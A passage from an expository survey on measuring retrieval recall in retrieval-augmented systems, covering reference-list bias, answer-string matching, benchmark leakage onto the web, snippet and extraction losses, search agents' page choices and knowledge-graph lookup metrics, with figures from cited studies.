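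Kochergin and Konovalov repeated the test on 777 turns from MTRAG to check whether RECOR's many decoys explained the result. MTRAG's conversations have no decoys, and annotators marked the relevant passages by hand. The precision of "no reference document" fell from .72 for the weakest of five retrievers to .50 for the two strongest, and the share of false misses rose from 23% to about 40%. MTRAG also records which passages the annotators rejected, and phi-4 accepted only 8% of those. But 56 of the vector retriever's 109 false misses rested entirely on passages that no annotator had seen for that turn.

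Kochergin and Konovalov are mainly concerned with readers that may decline to answer. If a benchmark treats every result without a reference document as insufficient, it penalises a reader that finds the answer in an unlisted page and rewards one that refuses. When they replaced the labels based on reference documents with phi-4's labels, 75 of 258 comparisons between readers and retrievers changed direction or statistical significance. Replacing phi-4 with Qwen3-14B changed 25 comparisons but reversed the direction of none.

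### Test sets that favour one system

A document usually gets onto a reference list because some search found it, so the list favours that search. Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, measured this on the question-answering contests at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where the list of relevant documents came from the contestants' own submissions. Lin removed each team's contributions from the list in turn and rescored that team's system. Every score fell, and the best system of 2003 dropped from .649 to .446, which would have put it seventh. An equally good system that had not taken part would therefore have looked much worse. MTRAG likewise acknowledges a probable bias towards the retriever its annotators used.

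The choice of questions can have the same effect. Redpine sells a search service over more than 20 million scientific articles. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) compares it with two web search services, Exa and Tavily, on a benchmark that Exa published. Each of the benchmark's 1,866 queries has one correct paper. A result counts as a hit if its DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) or, failing that, its title matches the paper's.

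Dorm and Vesterbacka kept only the queries whose correct paper was in Redpine's own index. There were 671, and they dropped three more because of a technical error. On the remaining 668, the recall was:

| | First result | First five | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redpine Science | 69.8% | 80.5% | 83.1% |
| Exa | 62.9% | 76.3% | 79.3% |
| Tavily | 48.2% | 57.5% | 60.9% |

They chose the queries before running any system, and they say that the figures are not comparable with scores on the full benchmark. They left out the other queries because those would measure what Redpine holds instead of how well it searches. This is a fair way to test a ranking method, but it measures recall only over Redpine's own index, and a user whose paper is missing from that index gets no answer. On the full benchmark, Redpine could have found at most 671 papers for 1,866 queries, or 36%, and at the rate it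 achieved it would have found about 30%. The restriction excludes every query whose paper is missing from Redpine's index, but the remaining queries may still include papers missing from Exa's or Tavily's.

Its lead over Exa is also less certain than it would be with 668 independent queries, because the benchmark includes several phrasings for each paper and covers only 101 papers. The gap at ten results is about 25 queries, or roughly four papers' worth. The matching rule may also add some false hits. It accepts a DOI that appears in the text of a result, so a different article that lists the right paper in its references could pass.

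A fairer report would give both the share of queries whose paper is in the index and the recall on those queries. Their product is the recall a user gets, and a reader can see which of the two a competing system would need to beat.

### Matching the text of the answer

Searching the results for the answer's wording goes back to TREC, which began running question-answering contests in 1999. Each system returned a short answer with a document to support it, and people judged the two together. They marked a correct answer "unsupported" if the document didn't support it. These judgements were hard to reuse. As TREC's *Question Answering Collections* explains, a program can use a document's unique ID to tell whether people have already judged it, but a new system will hardly ever return exactly the same answer string as an old one.

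TREC's partial solution was the *answer pattern*, a regular expression that matches several ways of writing an answer. A pattern for Mount Everest might accept "Mount Everest", "Mt. Everest" or "Everest". A program can then score any new answer, but this doesn't check whether the document supports the answer.

Lin examined two ways of using these patterns. *Strict* scoring required the answer to match the pattern and the document to be on TREC's list of relevant documents. *Lenient* scoring required only the pattern match. To test strict scoring, a person answered the first hundred questions of the 2002 contest by hand from the document collection. These answers should have scored close to 1, but they scored .53, mostly because TREC had listed only about four relevant documents per question and the person had often used others.

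Lenient scoring errs in the opposite direction, by accepting documents that contain the answer but don't support it. One question asked who the first black heavyweight champion was. A system correctly answered Jack Johnson but cited an article on Joe Louis, which called Louis the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to get close to the title. The article names Johnson but doesn't say he was the first. Lin reports that one system, which took its answers from the web and then looked for support in TREC's collection, failed to find a supporting document for about a quarter of its correct answers. If only three in four matching answers have support, lenient scoring inflates the score by a third. Because of such problems, Lin and Katz (2006) built a small, reusable test collection by hand.

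That quarter comes from a system that already had the answer and was looking for a document to cite, so it is not a general error rate for text matching. Chance matches are probably more common in that setup, because a search that starts from the question isn't steered by the answer towards pages that merely mention the name.

Later work on vector search, often called dense retrieval, adopted a test much like lenient scoring. The "top-k retrieval accuracy" of *Generation-Augmented Retrieval* is one example. The algorithm usually goes like this:

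1. Put the recorded answers and the retrieved passages in lower case, convert accented and special characters to a standard form, and remove punctuation.
2. Split them into words.
3. For each question, go through the first k passages and look for any recorded answer as an unbroken run of words.
4. Score 1 if one turns up and 0 if not, and average over the questions.

Matching whole words in step 3 keeps the answer "Iran" from matching "Tirana". It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time and works well for distinctive names. It works badly for several other kinds of answer:

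| Question | Recorded answer | Retrieved text | String found | Fact there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Franklin Roosevelt first take office? | 4 March 1933 | "Roosevelt took the oath on March 4, 1933." | no | yes |
| Does the Danube flow through Vienna? | yes | "Vienna lies on the Danube." | no | yes |
| How many papers has the author published? | 7 | a list of seven papers | no | yes |
| How many papers has the author published? | 7 | "The library is open 7 days a week." | yes | no |
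| Who was born first, Niels Bohr or Max Born? | Max Born | "Max Born shared the Nobel Prize in 1954." | yes | no |
| What did the patient die of? | heart attack | "The cause of death was a myocardial infarction." | no | yes |

Chen and colleagues give the example of the author's papers, and because of such cases they had annotators label gold documents by meaning. A list of alternative spellings can handle dates and some synonyms, but no list of alternatives helps with yes/no questions, since a passage almost never states its fact as "yes". Comparison questions are prone to chance matches, which probably raised their scores in the June version of CRAG. A tester can instead check for the underlying facts, here the two birth dates, if the test set records them.

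The errors also depend on how much text the search returns. Chance matches accumulate as k grows, much like a judge's false hits. Paraphrases cause fewer misses, because a longer list is more likely to include a passage with the recorded wording. For both reasons, text matching tends to make long lists of results look better than they should compared with short ones.

A passage with matching words may look relevant but concern another year or another person of the same name. For this reason, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had the quoted passages read in context when they moved their questions to the new collection. Combining text matching with page matching doesn't solve the problem. Counting a hit when either test passes includes the false hits of both, as in CRAG's two steps, while requiring both tests to pass gives strict scoring, which rejected almost half of the hand-made answers.

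### Test answers leaked onto the web

A search of the open web may also return the test questions themselves, posted with their answers on exam-preparation sites, in forums or in public data repositories. Such a page contains the answer text, so an answer-matching program would count it as a success, and a sufficiency judge probably would too. The search would then get credit for an answer it might not have found if nobody had posted the question. Page matching is less affected, because the recorded reference page is unlikely to be an exam forum.

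Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured such leaks on six sets of medical questions and sorted them into three levels. In the mildest, the search results include an address that points to test material, such as a data repository or a site of exam flashcards. They detected these by matching addresses against a list of patterns. In the middle level, a retrieved page contains the wording of the question or its source passage, but not the answer. Here they measured the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question, as a fraction of the question's length. In the most serious, the page contains both the question and its answer. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to read pages for these leaks.

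They ran most of the tests with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent from Alibaba. The counts they give for each set come to:

| Question set | Questions | Suspicious address in the results | Question and answer both leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 544 | 30% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical part) | 149 | 48% | 2.0% |
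| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% |

MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, which people have copied widely. The true rates of full leaks are probably a little higher than measured, since the language model found 83% of the leaks, with no false positives, on Medbullets, the one set where people checked all the questions. A suspicious address alone is a poor sign of a leak, since only a third of the questions with one had a leaked answer even on MedMCQA, and about one in forty did on MedXpertQA.

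A leak raises a recall estimate only when the search did not find the answer elsewhere. Suppose a search finds ordinary pages with the answer for 60% of the questions, and finds leaked copies for a quarter of the questions, independently of whether it found an ordinary page. Text matching would then report a recall of 70%, because a quarter of the remaining 40% become hits. At a leak rate of 2% or 3%, the distortion would be about one point.

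How often an agent visits a page with the question and its answer depends heavily on the search engine as well as on the questions. Wang and colleagues found that, on the first 100 questions of MedQA, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such a page for 60, an agent from Step for 9, and one from Valyu for none. Valyu appears to search selected sources such as PubMed, the database of medical papers. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its agent visited such a page for 78% of questions. A difference in recall between two search engines can therefore reflect which of them indexes more exam sites.

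The PubMedQA figure also shows that a leak can be hard to tell from a success. Wang and colleagues are testing whether agents can reason, so they treat finding the article behind a question as a shortcut, but in a retrieval test, finding that article is the task. Someone measuring recall should therefore remove copies of the test but keep the original sources. A check based only on overlapping words can't separate the two when a question repeats a sentence from its source. Wang and colleagues recommend running tests in a closed collection and restricting access to the questions. If a test has to run on the live web, it is safer to use questions written shortly beforehand and kept private, though they need new reference answers and, for page matching, new reference pages.

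## Snippets, full pages and the text that reaches the model

Recall also depends on which version of the search results the tester checks. A result begins as an entry in a list, with a title, an address and a snippet. The system may then fetch the page and extract its readable text. Last, it copies some of this text into the reader's prompt. A tester can measure recall at any of three points:

1. *In the result list.* A page that answers the question is among the first k results.
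2. *In the extracted text.* The needed facts are in the text that the system got from those pages.
3. *In the prompt.* The needed facts are in the text that the reader receives.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. For each one it fetches the first ten pages and has room for 4,000 tokens in the prompt.

| Point | What went wrong on the way there | Questions lost | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
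| Result list | None of the ten pages has the answer | 12 | 88 |
| Extracted text | For 6 questions the site blocked the program, and for 5 the extractor dropped the table with the answer | 11 | 77 |
| Prompt | The answer came after the point where the system cut the text | 12 | 65 |

The same system has a recall of 88%, 77% or 65% depending on which text is checked, so two teams running it could report 88% and 65% and both be correct. The losses also need different fixes. A larger index might recover some of the first 12 questions but not the next 11. Better ranking might recover some of the last 12, because higher-ranked pages are less likely to be cut from the prompt.

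Matching pages measures only the first point, and it can count a hit when the search returns the wrong part of the right page. *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (2026), for example, counts a hit when the search returns any slice of a page that contains the answer, even if the answer is in another slice.

### What a snippet leaves out

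A search engine usually makes the snippet after it receives the query. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (Fukada and Mizuno, 2026) describes how the engine takes text mostly from the page, and sometimes from the page's metadata, favouring text relevant to the query. Site owners can shorten the snippet or forbid it. Snippets are meant to help a person decide whether to click, so they often omit the fact that the person wants. A search for who wrote the music for a film might produce a snippet with the film's title and the start of the plot, while the composer's name is further down the page in a list of credits, under "Score".

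Fukada and Mizuno used snippets to find the suppliers and customers of Chinese companies. For a sample of 100 companies, a language model extracted 3,488 distinct business relations from 12,704 snippets. It extracted 69,024 from the full pages behind those snippets, about 20 times as many, but read 251 times as many tokens. The comparison doesn't measure recall, because it doesn't show how many of the relations were true, and a long page may name many firms irrelevant to the search.

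Only 8,419 of the 12,704 pages gave usable text. For the other third, the system had only the snippet. Full pages are therefore not always better than snippets, and a system that discards the snippet when it fetches the page can lose a fact it already had.

Yang and colleagues report in *CRAG* that full pages "increase the recall by about 20%" over snippets. They don't specify in the text whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth more, or how many results they counted. If it applies to all 50 pages, where recall was 85%, snippets alone would have a recall of about 65% on the first reading and 71% on the second. A system that read only snippets would then lack the answers to between a sixth and a quarter of the questions that the full pages could answer.

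*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results, represented by titles, addresses and snippets, with the answers of AI search services. A language model listed the concepts that came up across these texts and checked which text mentioned which concept. Google's results covered 78% of the concepts on average, and the AI services between 71% and 78%. A small pilot on 60 queries used the full pages instead, 7.4 per query on average. The pages covered 95% of the concepts, and the AI services 50% to 67%.

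The AI services probably scored lower here because the full pages enlarged the pool, which can lower relative recall. About 21% of the concepts appeared only in the full pages, and many of these had little to do with the query, such as "Cold War Context" and "Future Gaming Trends" for a question about when Tetris was created. Kirsten and colleagues give no snippet figure for the same 60 queries, so the difference can't be calculated, and a concept is broader than an answer. The pilot does support the general point that snippets leave out much of what the pages contain.

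### Getting the text out of a page

A web page's source is mostly code. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction*, cite a median of about 223,000 tokens per page in August 2025, of which about 9,000 remain after removing scripts and styling. An extractor has to remove this code without removing the answer. Some sites keep their text inside scripts, so deleting all scripts also deletes the text.

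The IndexLM paper compared its own extractor with several others. IndexLM splits a page into numbered blocks, and a small language model outputs the numbers of the blocks to keep. In one test, the extractors had to find the main content of 62 pages, which five people had marked by hand. In another, they had to find the text relevant to a particular question. A third test gave the output to a reader model, Qwen3-4B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and scored its answers by their word overlap with the reference answers.

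| Extractor | Main content kept | Text bearing on the question kept | Answer score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that convert the page to plain formatting | 94% | not tested | 43 |
| Chunks ranked by similarity to the question | not tested | 84% | 49 |
| ReaderLM-v2, a model that rewrites the page | 81% | 60% | 47 |
| HtmlRAG, which prunes the page's structure | 78% | 16% | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B with an instruction to extract | 70% | 32% | 52 |
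| IndexLM (largest version) | 92% | 40% | 55 |

The extractor that kept the most relevant text, at 84%, did worse in the answer test than one that kept 40%. It kept nearly everything, and less than 2% of its output was relevant. Most question sets in the answer test had about 30 pages per question, so the system had to discard most of that output when it filled the prompt. An extractor can therefore have excellent recall at the second point and cause a loss at the third. These percentages are also shares of words, and one sentence from a marked paragraph may be enough for an answer.

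The main-content figures probably overstate performance a little, because the test includes only the 62 of 100 marked pages on which the annotators agreed closely, and those pages are likely to have a clear layout.

### Cutting the text to fit

Most systems shorten each result, limit the length of the whole prompt, or both. How often this cuts out the answer depends on where in a page the answer tends to be.

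In their main experiments on BrowseComp-Plus, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave the agent five results per search and cut each document to its first 512 tokens. The documents average 5,179 words, so the agent received well under a tenth of a typical one. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one gold document still contained the answer after the cut. The other 13.5% would be misses at the third point even if the search returned every gold document.

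The real loss is probably larger, because the search may return a gold document in which the answer comes late and miss the one in which it comes early. The 86.5% also covers only the final answer, but these questions depend on several clues, which may appear further into other documents. When the agent could open whole documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question. Qwen3-32B opened about one document for every four questions and gained little. Even a perfect search can return too much text for the prompt. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B only the evidence documents, the full set exceeded its context window for 50 of the 830 questions.

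Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, limited the total text to 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens and had a sufficiency judge label the results. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made a modest difference to the share of sufficient cases, and raising it to 10,000 made almost none. But two of their three question sets came with short passages, five for each HotpotQA question and 20 for each question in MuSiQue, another set whose questions combine several facts. The 6,000-token limit probably cut little of that text, so the result is weak evidence about systems that read ten long web pages.

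The largest loss of this kind is in *CRAG*, where Yang and colleagues found that for over 30% of the questions, the answer was in the web results but not in the prompt. They attribute this to the prompt limit of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. If 85% of the questions had their answer in the 50 pages, at most about 55% had it in the prompt.

Part of that loss may have come from the snippets. The systems filled their prompts with snippets in the order of the search results, so a fact that appeared only in the full page could not have been included, however long the prompt was. If snippet recall was between 65% and 71%, the snippets would account for 14 to 20 of the 30 points and the prompt limit for the rest. A longer prompt would recover only the points lost to the prompt limit.

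The number of pages rose from five in the competition's second task to 50 in the third. Accuracy rose only from 41.3% to 43.6% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 37.5% to 40.6% for Llama 3 70B, although the estimated recall of the result list is 16 points higher at 50 pages than at the top five.

### Agents that choose what to open

With a search agent, the text that reaches the model depends on which pages the agent opens, because it sees a list of previews and opens only some of them. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, as agents on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Each search returned five titles with 500-character previews. Opening a page returned 6,000 characters, less than a fifth of the average document.

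Qwen3.5 found 50.4% of the gold documents but opened a gold document in only 31% of its runs. Nemotron found 24.6% and opened one in 9%. The gap between each pair of figures only roughly measures what is lost between finding and opening documents, because the first is a share of documents and the second a share of runs. A model that doesn't open a gold document may still get the fact from its preview or from another document.

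In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues put a gold document at the top of the first result list, so recall at the first point was 100% by design. The agents still opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt gave higher accuracy than putting the document at the top of the list, by 35 points for Qwen3.5 and 18 points for Nemotron. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide, and the gain for Nemotron could be close to zero.

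Recall in the result list can improve with little change in how often the agent opens a gold document or answers correctly. In runs where the conversation already contained a wrong answer from the same model, going from five to 20 results per search raised the recall of gold documents by 8.6 points. The share of runs in which the agent opened a gold document hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 6.

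*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar gap in a test where an agent has to identify one scientific paper from a description. Li and Zhao recorded whether the paper appeared in a result list and whether the agent then searched its text. On 540 questions, they compared an agent that used the whole question as its query with one that wrote short keyword queries.

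| | Whole question | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Right paper in a result list | 207 (38%) | 476 (88%) |
| Wrong answer, paper listed but never inspected | 67 (12%) | 277 (51%) |
| Correct answer | 96 (18%) | 133 (25%) |

Keywords raised recall in the result list by 50 points and accuracy by seven points. The agent with keywords inspected the right paper on 191 questions and answered 125 of them correctly. On the 285 questions where the right paper was listed but not inspected, the agent answered eight correctly. Inspection may not have caused all of that difference, since an agent tends to inspect papers that already seem to fit. Poor ranking doesn't explain why the agent skipped so many of the right papers, because it never inspected the right paper on 83 of the 175 questions where that paper first appeared in the top five.

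Li and Zhao then forced the agent to inspect a paper after each search as long as any candidate remained unread. The agent made 27% more inspections but reached the right paper on only eight more questions, and accuracy stayed at 24.6%. The 88% is also higher than one could expect elsewhere, because Li and Zhao made sure the full-text collection included the papers the questions asked for.

What an agent reads affects what it searches for next, so a loss at the second point can cause a miss at the first. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes an agent that ran 64 searches for an obscure musician without opening a single page. It never found the reference page and guessed Tyler, The Creator, when the answer was Gyedu-Blay Ambolley, a Ghanaian highlife artist. This single case illustrates why a tester needs a log of the whole run. Pagadala and colleagues recommend recording the queries, the ranked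 results, the pages opened and the exact passages that entered the prompt. With that log, a tester can compute recall at each point from the same run.

### One page at a time, or all together

Whichever point the tester chooses, the text may be too long for a sufficiency judge to read at once, and the easy solution is to split it. Joren and colleagues did this for FLAMe, one of the judge models they tried, because it has a small context window. They cut the retrieved text into chunks of 1,600 tokens, asked FLAMe about each one separately, and counted the whole text as sufficient if FLAMe labelled any chunk sufficient.

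Judging each passage separately works when a single passage can answer the question. It fails when the facts are in different places, as with the birth dates of Bohr and Born. Suppose the question is where Bob was born. One page says that Bob's mother is Alice, and another says that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Joren and colleagues count the two facts together as sufficient, but neither page is sufficient alone, so even a perfect judge will reject both, and the question will be wrongly counted as a miss.

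The rule can also produce false hits. If one page says that a painter died in 1931 and another says 1934, each passes because it gives a definite answer. A judge who sees both pages finds a contradiction, which Joren and colleagues count as insufficient unless the text resolves it. Judging more chunks also gives more chances for a wrong acceptance, and these errors can add up over CRAG's 50 pages.

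Judging all the text together avoids these problems, but the judge needs a context window large enough to hold it and has to notice two short facts among many pages. A middle way is to list the facts that the question depends on, have the judge check each fact against each page, and count a hit only if each fact is supported by at least one page. This is close to the hop coverage that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues measured, and no page has to contain everything. However, somebody must write the list, and for a chain of facts that person has to know the intermediate answers, such as the name of Bob's mother.

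### Complete-evidence recall

Such a list permits two ways of scoring. *Partial credit* works like evidence recall, so each question scores the share of its facts or documents that the search found. *Complete-evidence recall* is all or nothing. If E is the set that a question needs, R the set that the system retrieved and N the number of questions, then

complete-evidence recall = (number of questions for which R contains all of E) / N

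Partial-credit recall and complete-evidence recall can rank systems differently. Suppose there are four questions that need two facts each. One search finds exactly one fact for every question, and another finds both facts for two questions and nothing for the other two. Both get 50% under partial credit, but the first gets 0% on complete-evidence recall and the second gets 50%. Only the second search lets a reader answer any of the questions from the retrieved text.

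A search is usually less likely to find every fact when a question needs more of them. If a search finds each fact 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will find both facts for 64% of two-fact questions and all four for 41% of four-fact questions. Real searches usually do somewhat better, because when one fact behind a question is easy to find, the others tend to be too.

In *More Context, Same Budget*, Nguy (2026) used the strict measure to compare two ways of filling a prompt on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. Both started from the same BM25 ranking and had the same limits on passages and tokens. The first added the highest-ranked passages until the space ran out, and the prompt contained the complete evidence for 34.5% of the questions. The second reserved part of the space for passages linked to the top results, and the prompt contained the complete evidence for 58.3%.

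One question from the test set shows why links can help. It asks for the former band of the member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the planned release of the album *Apple*. One passage identifies the member as Andrew Wood, and another says that he used to sing for Malfunkshun. The second passage has few words in common with the question, so a word-based ranking tends to place it low, but a link from Wood leads to it. The gain was 28.7 points on questions like this one, where one fact leads to the next, and 4.2 points on questions that compare two things.

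The linked passages also pushed out necessary evidence on 192 questions that the simple method had covered. BM25 is a weak baseline for this kind of question, and Nguy withholds some details of how the second method divides the space, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. The test didn't include a reader model, so the 23.8-point gain is in available evidence and may not carry over to the answers.

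Complete-evidence recall is close to answer recall as defined here, since both require every needed fact. But complete-evidence recall relies on a recorded list, and requiring every item compounds any errors in the list. If a tenth of the facts a search finds are on unlisted pages, a two-fact question has about a 19% chance of counting as a miss even though the search found both facts. Nguy also found a question about the basketball player Jimmy Butler whose official evidence includes a sentence beyond the end of the recorded article, so no search could score a hit on that question.

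## Recall of knowledge-graph lookups

A system that looks up a fact in a knowledge graph doesn't have to dig it out of a web page, but it does have to find the right node among thousands or millions and follow the right relation from it. CRAG lets competing systems reach its graph data through a set of interfaces, functions that a program calls with a name or a code. One of them, `get_price_history(ticker)`, takes a company's stock-market symbol and returns its past share prices. Suppose the question is "At what price did Delta shares close on 1 March 2024?" The lookup has four steps, and each can fail:

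| Step | Correct result | Example of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the entity | "Delta" is the name of a company | The program finds no name in the question and looks nothing up |
| Match it to a node | DAL, the symbol of Delta Air Lines | DLA, the symbol of the clothing maker Delta Apparel |
| Choose the relation or interface | `get_price_history("DAL")` | A call that returns the company's market value |
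| Return the triples | A list that includes the closing price on 1 March | The history has no entry for that day, or the system cuts the list short before it |

An empty result is easy to detect, but a call with the wrong symbol is more dangerous because it returns a complete and accurate price list for another company.

*Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (Potdar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple evaluates a question-answering service with much the same steps. People label the correct entity, relation and answer for each query, and a program compares these labels with the service's output to find where the lookup went wrong. For "Who won Paris", the lookup failed at the entity, because "Paris" could refer to the Paris Masters in tennis or the Paris–Roubaix cycling race. For "When the nexxt Tourde France", it failed at the relation.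 "How many cells in human body" needed a relation that the service didn't support. For "When is the oscars in 2026", the service interpreted the query correctly, but the graph didn't have the date because nobody had published it yet.

They report an "end-to-end coverage" that is easily mistaken for recall. It is the share of queries for which the service predicted any entity and relation, right or wrong. Their precision is the share of those predictions that were correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all queries for which the service predicted the correct entity and relation, which is roughly the most the lookup could answer. For one version of the service, this is 86% on the easiest of three query sets (95.7% × 90.0%) and 30% on the hardest (58.3% × 50.6%). Reading the 58.3% coverage on the hardest set as recall would nearly double the true figure.

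### Whether the graph holds the fact and whether the lookup returns it

The Oscars query failed because the graph lacked the necessary facts, and the Paris query failed because the lookup didn't return facts that were in the graph. *Graph coverage* is the share of questions for which the graph contains the necessary facts. *Lookup recall* is the share of those questions for which the system returned the facts. Answer recall is the product of the two, as with Redpine's index of papers.

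A tester can tell the two kinds of failure apart for a single question by running the lookup with the entity and relation that a person recorded as correct. If the lookup still returns nothing, the graph lacks the fact.

CRAG-MM, the benchmark with questions about photographs, shows how far apart the two figures can be. Its image search turns a photograph into a vector and returns the most similar pictures from an index of 68,000 images of 26,000 entities, along with the data stored about the entities they show. For a photograph of a New York skyscraper, it returned the record of 8 Spruce Street, including its architect, opening date and number of floors (76). Because the system gets the whole record, it doesn't have to choose a relation, and the lookup depends almost entirely on matching the photograph to the right entity.

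Wang and colleagues found that the CRAG-MM index holds 93.4% of the entities the questions ask about. Searching with the full photograph found the right entity for only 51.9%, and cropping the photograph by hand raised this to 58.0%. Lookup recall for entities in the index was 51.9/93.4, or 56%, with the full photograph and 62% with cropping. With the full photograph, 6.6% of all the entities were missed because the index lacked them and 41.5% because the search failed to match them. Adding every missing entity would raise the 51.9% by only about four points if the search matched the new entities as often as the old ones.

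The 93.4% is high partly because the team deliberately included other pictures of the entities its questions ask about. It then added up to 30 similar-looking images of different things for each photograph. Both figures measure how often the search finds the right entity, such as a building. That entity's record may lack the fact the question asks for, so the search probably returns the answer less often.

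CRAG's graph questions have a similar advantage, because a lookup in the graph that supplied their answers should cover nearly all of them. (The 74% recall for these questions was measured on web search.) A sample of real queries can also overstate coverage, because people learn what a service can answer and stop asking about the rest. Potdar and colleagues therefore add queries that the service failed to answer, and variants of those queries about other entities of the same type.

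### Facts that are stored but out of reach

A fact can be in the graph and still be impossible to reach from the entities in the question. Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Wikontic*, used a language model to build graphs from the passages supplied with 80 MuSiQue questions. They then checked whether the answer was a node in the graph, and whether it lay within five or ten links of an entity named in the question:

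| Method of building the graph | Answer anywhere in the graph | Within five links | Within ten links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikontic | 96% | 66% | 69% |
| HippoRAG | 96% | 68% | 69% |
| AriGraph | 80% | 40% | 41% |

For Wikontic, 77 of the 80 graphs (96%) contained the answer, but in 22 of those the answer was more than ten links away or not connected at all. Most of the 22 were probably not connected, because the graphs have only about 250 entities each and going from five links to ten reached only two more answers. The 96% may also be a little high, since the test treated two names as the same if one contained the other. Facts can also be lost while the graph is being built. When Chepurova and colleagues left out *qualifiers* (details such as the year attached to a triple about a film's director), the share of graphs containing the answer fell from 96% to 85%.

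Connections can break when the same person or thing has two nodes. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) gives the invented example "Did the director of *Inception* also direct *Interstellar*?" The lookup returns both films but no path between them, because one film is linked to "Christopher Nolan" and the other to "Chris Nolan". Many systems also follow only a few links or keep only the highest-scoring paths, so they miss an answer that lies further away.

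TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose three checks that need no reference answer and can run before the reader writes anything. They check whether the entities named in the question are in the graph, whether the lookup retrieved them, and whether a path connects them. The first check that fails shows where to look for the fault. A lookup can pass all three and still fail, because the path may run through an irrelevant relation. The third check is also of little use when a question names only one entity.

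### Four measures of a hit

Researchers use at least four measures of what a lookup returned:

- *Answer-entity recall* is the share of a question's answers that appear as nodes in the retrieved triples. Some researchers count a question only if all its answers are there.
- *Path coverage* is the share of questions for which the system returned at least one correct path from the question's entity to an answer.
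- *Shortest-path triple recall* is the share of triples on the shortest paths between the question's entities and its answers that the system returned. A program can find these paths without anyone labelling them.
- *Labelled-triple recall* is the share of triples marked as relevant by a person or a language model that the system returned.

The answer to "Where was the director of *Inception* born?" is London, and the graph also records that part of the film was shot there. The shortest path from the film to the answer is therefore a single triple about the filming location, which doesn't help answer the question.

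| Retrieved triples | Answer entity | Correct path | Shortest-path triples | Relevant triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Inception, filming location, London) | yes | no | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| (Christopher Nolan, place of birth, London) | yes | no | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan) | no | no | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| The director and the place of birth together | yes | yes | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

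In the first two rows, the answer node is present, but the triples don't connect it to the film through its director. The shortest-path measure gives the useless triple a full score and the complete evidence a zero. Only path coverage gives a yes-or-no result that separates the last row from the others, so it is the closest of the four to answer recall.

In *Simple Is Effective*, Li, Miao and Li (2024) computed three of these measures for the same retrievers on WebQSP, a set of questions about the large public knowledge graph Freebase. For the labelled triples, they had GPT-4o mark up to 20 relevant triples per question.

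| Retriever | Shortest-path triples | GPT-4o's triples | Answer entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphRAG (their own), which scores each triple with a small neural network | 88.3% | 86.5% | 94.4% |
| Ranking triples by similarity to the question | 71.4% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| RoG, which uses a language model to predict paths | 71.3% | 38.8% | 80.7% |
| GNN-RAG, which predicts answers and then finds paths to them | 52.2% | 40.5% | 81.8% |
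| Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer, which searches for paths | 5.8% | 6.2% | 74.0% |

RoG scores ten points higher than the similarity ranking on recall of answer entities but 33 points lower on recall of the triples GPT-4o labeled as relevant. Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer found about three quarters of the answer entities but almost none of the shortest-path triples or GPT-4o's triples. It may have reached many answers by other routes or written the same facts in a different form. Li and colleagues trained SubgraphRAG on the shortest paths and say that RoG had the same training signal, so a high score on shortest-path triples partly shows that a retriever has learned its training target. GPT-4o's labels are a more independent check, and SubgraphRAG scores about the same on them.

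The averages also don't show how badly similarity ranking does when a question takes two steps. It found 94% of the answers one link from the question's entity but 25% of those two links away, while SubgraphRAG found 98% and 88%. If a question asks where a film's director was born, the triple that gives the birthplace doesn't mention the film, so it has little in common with the question.

Papers can use the same term for different measures. *S-Path-RAG* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines "answer coverage" as the share of questions with at least one correct path retrieved, which is path coverage. But it also reports 78.2% coverage for ChatGPT, which it lists as a plain language model rather than a system that uses the graph. That result doesn't fit the definition, so the paper's figures are hard to compare with those in other papers.

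### An audit of ideal subgraphs

To test how readers use graph data, researchers often skip the retriever and build an ideal set of triples from the recorded query. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, did this for 125 Wikidata questions. Each set had 50 triples, including those the query passes through and real facts about nearby entities. Canedo then checked whether every recorded answer appeared in the set, leaving out questions whose answer is a count.

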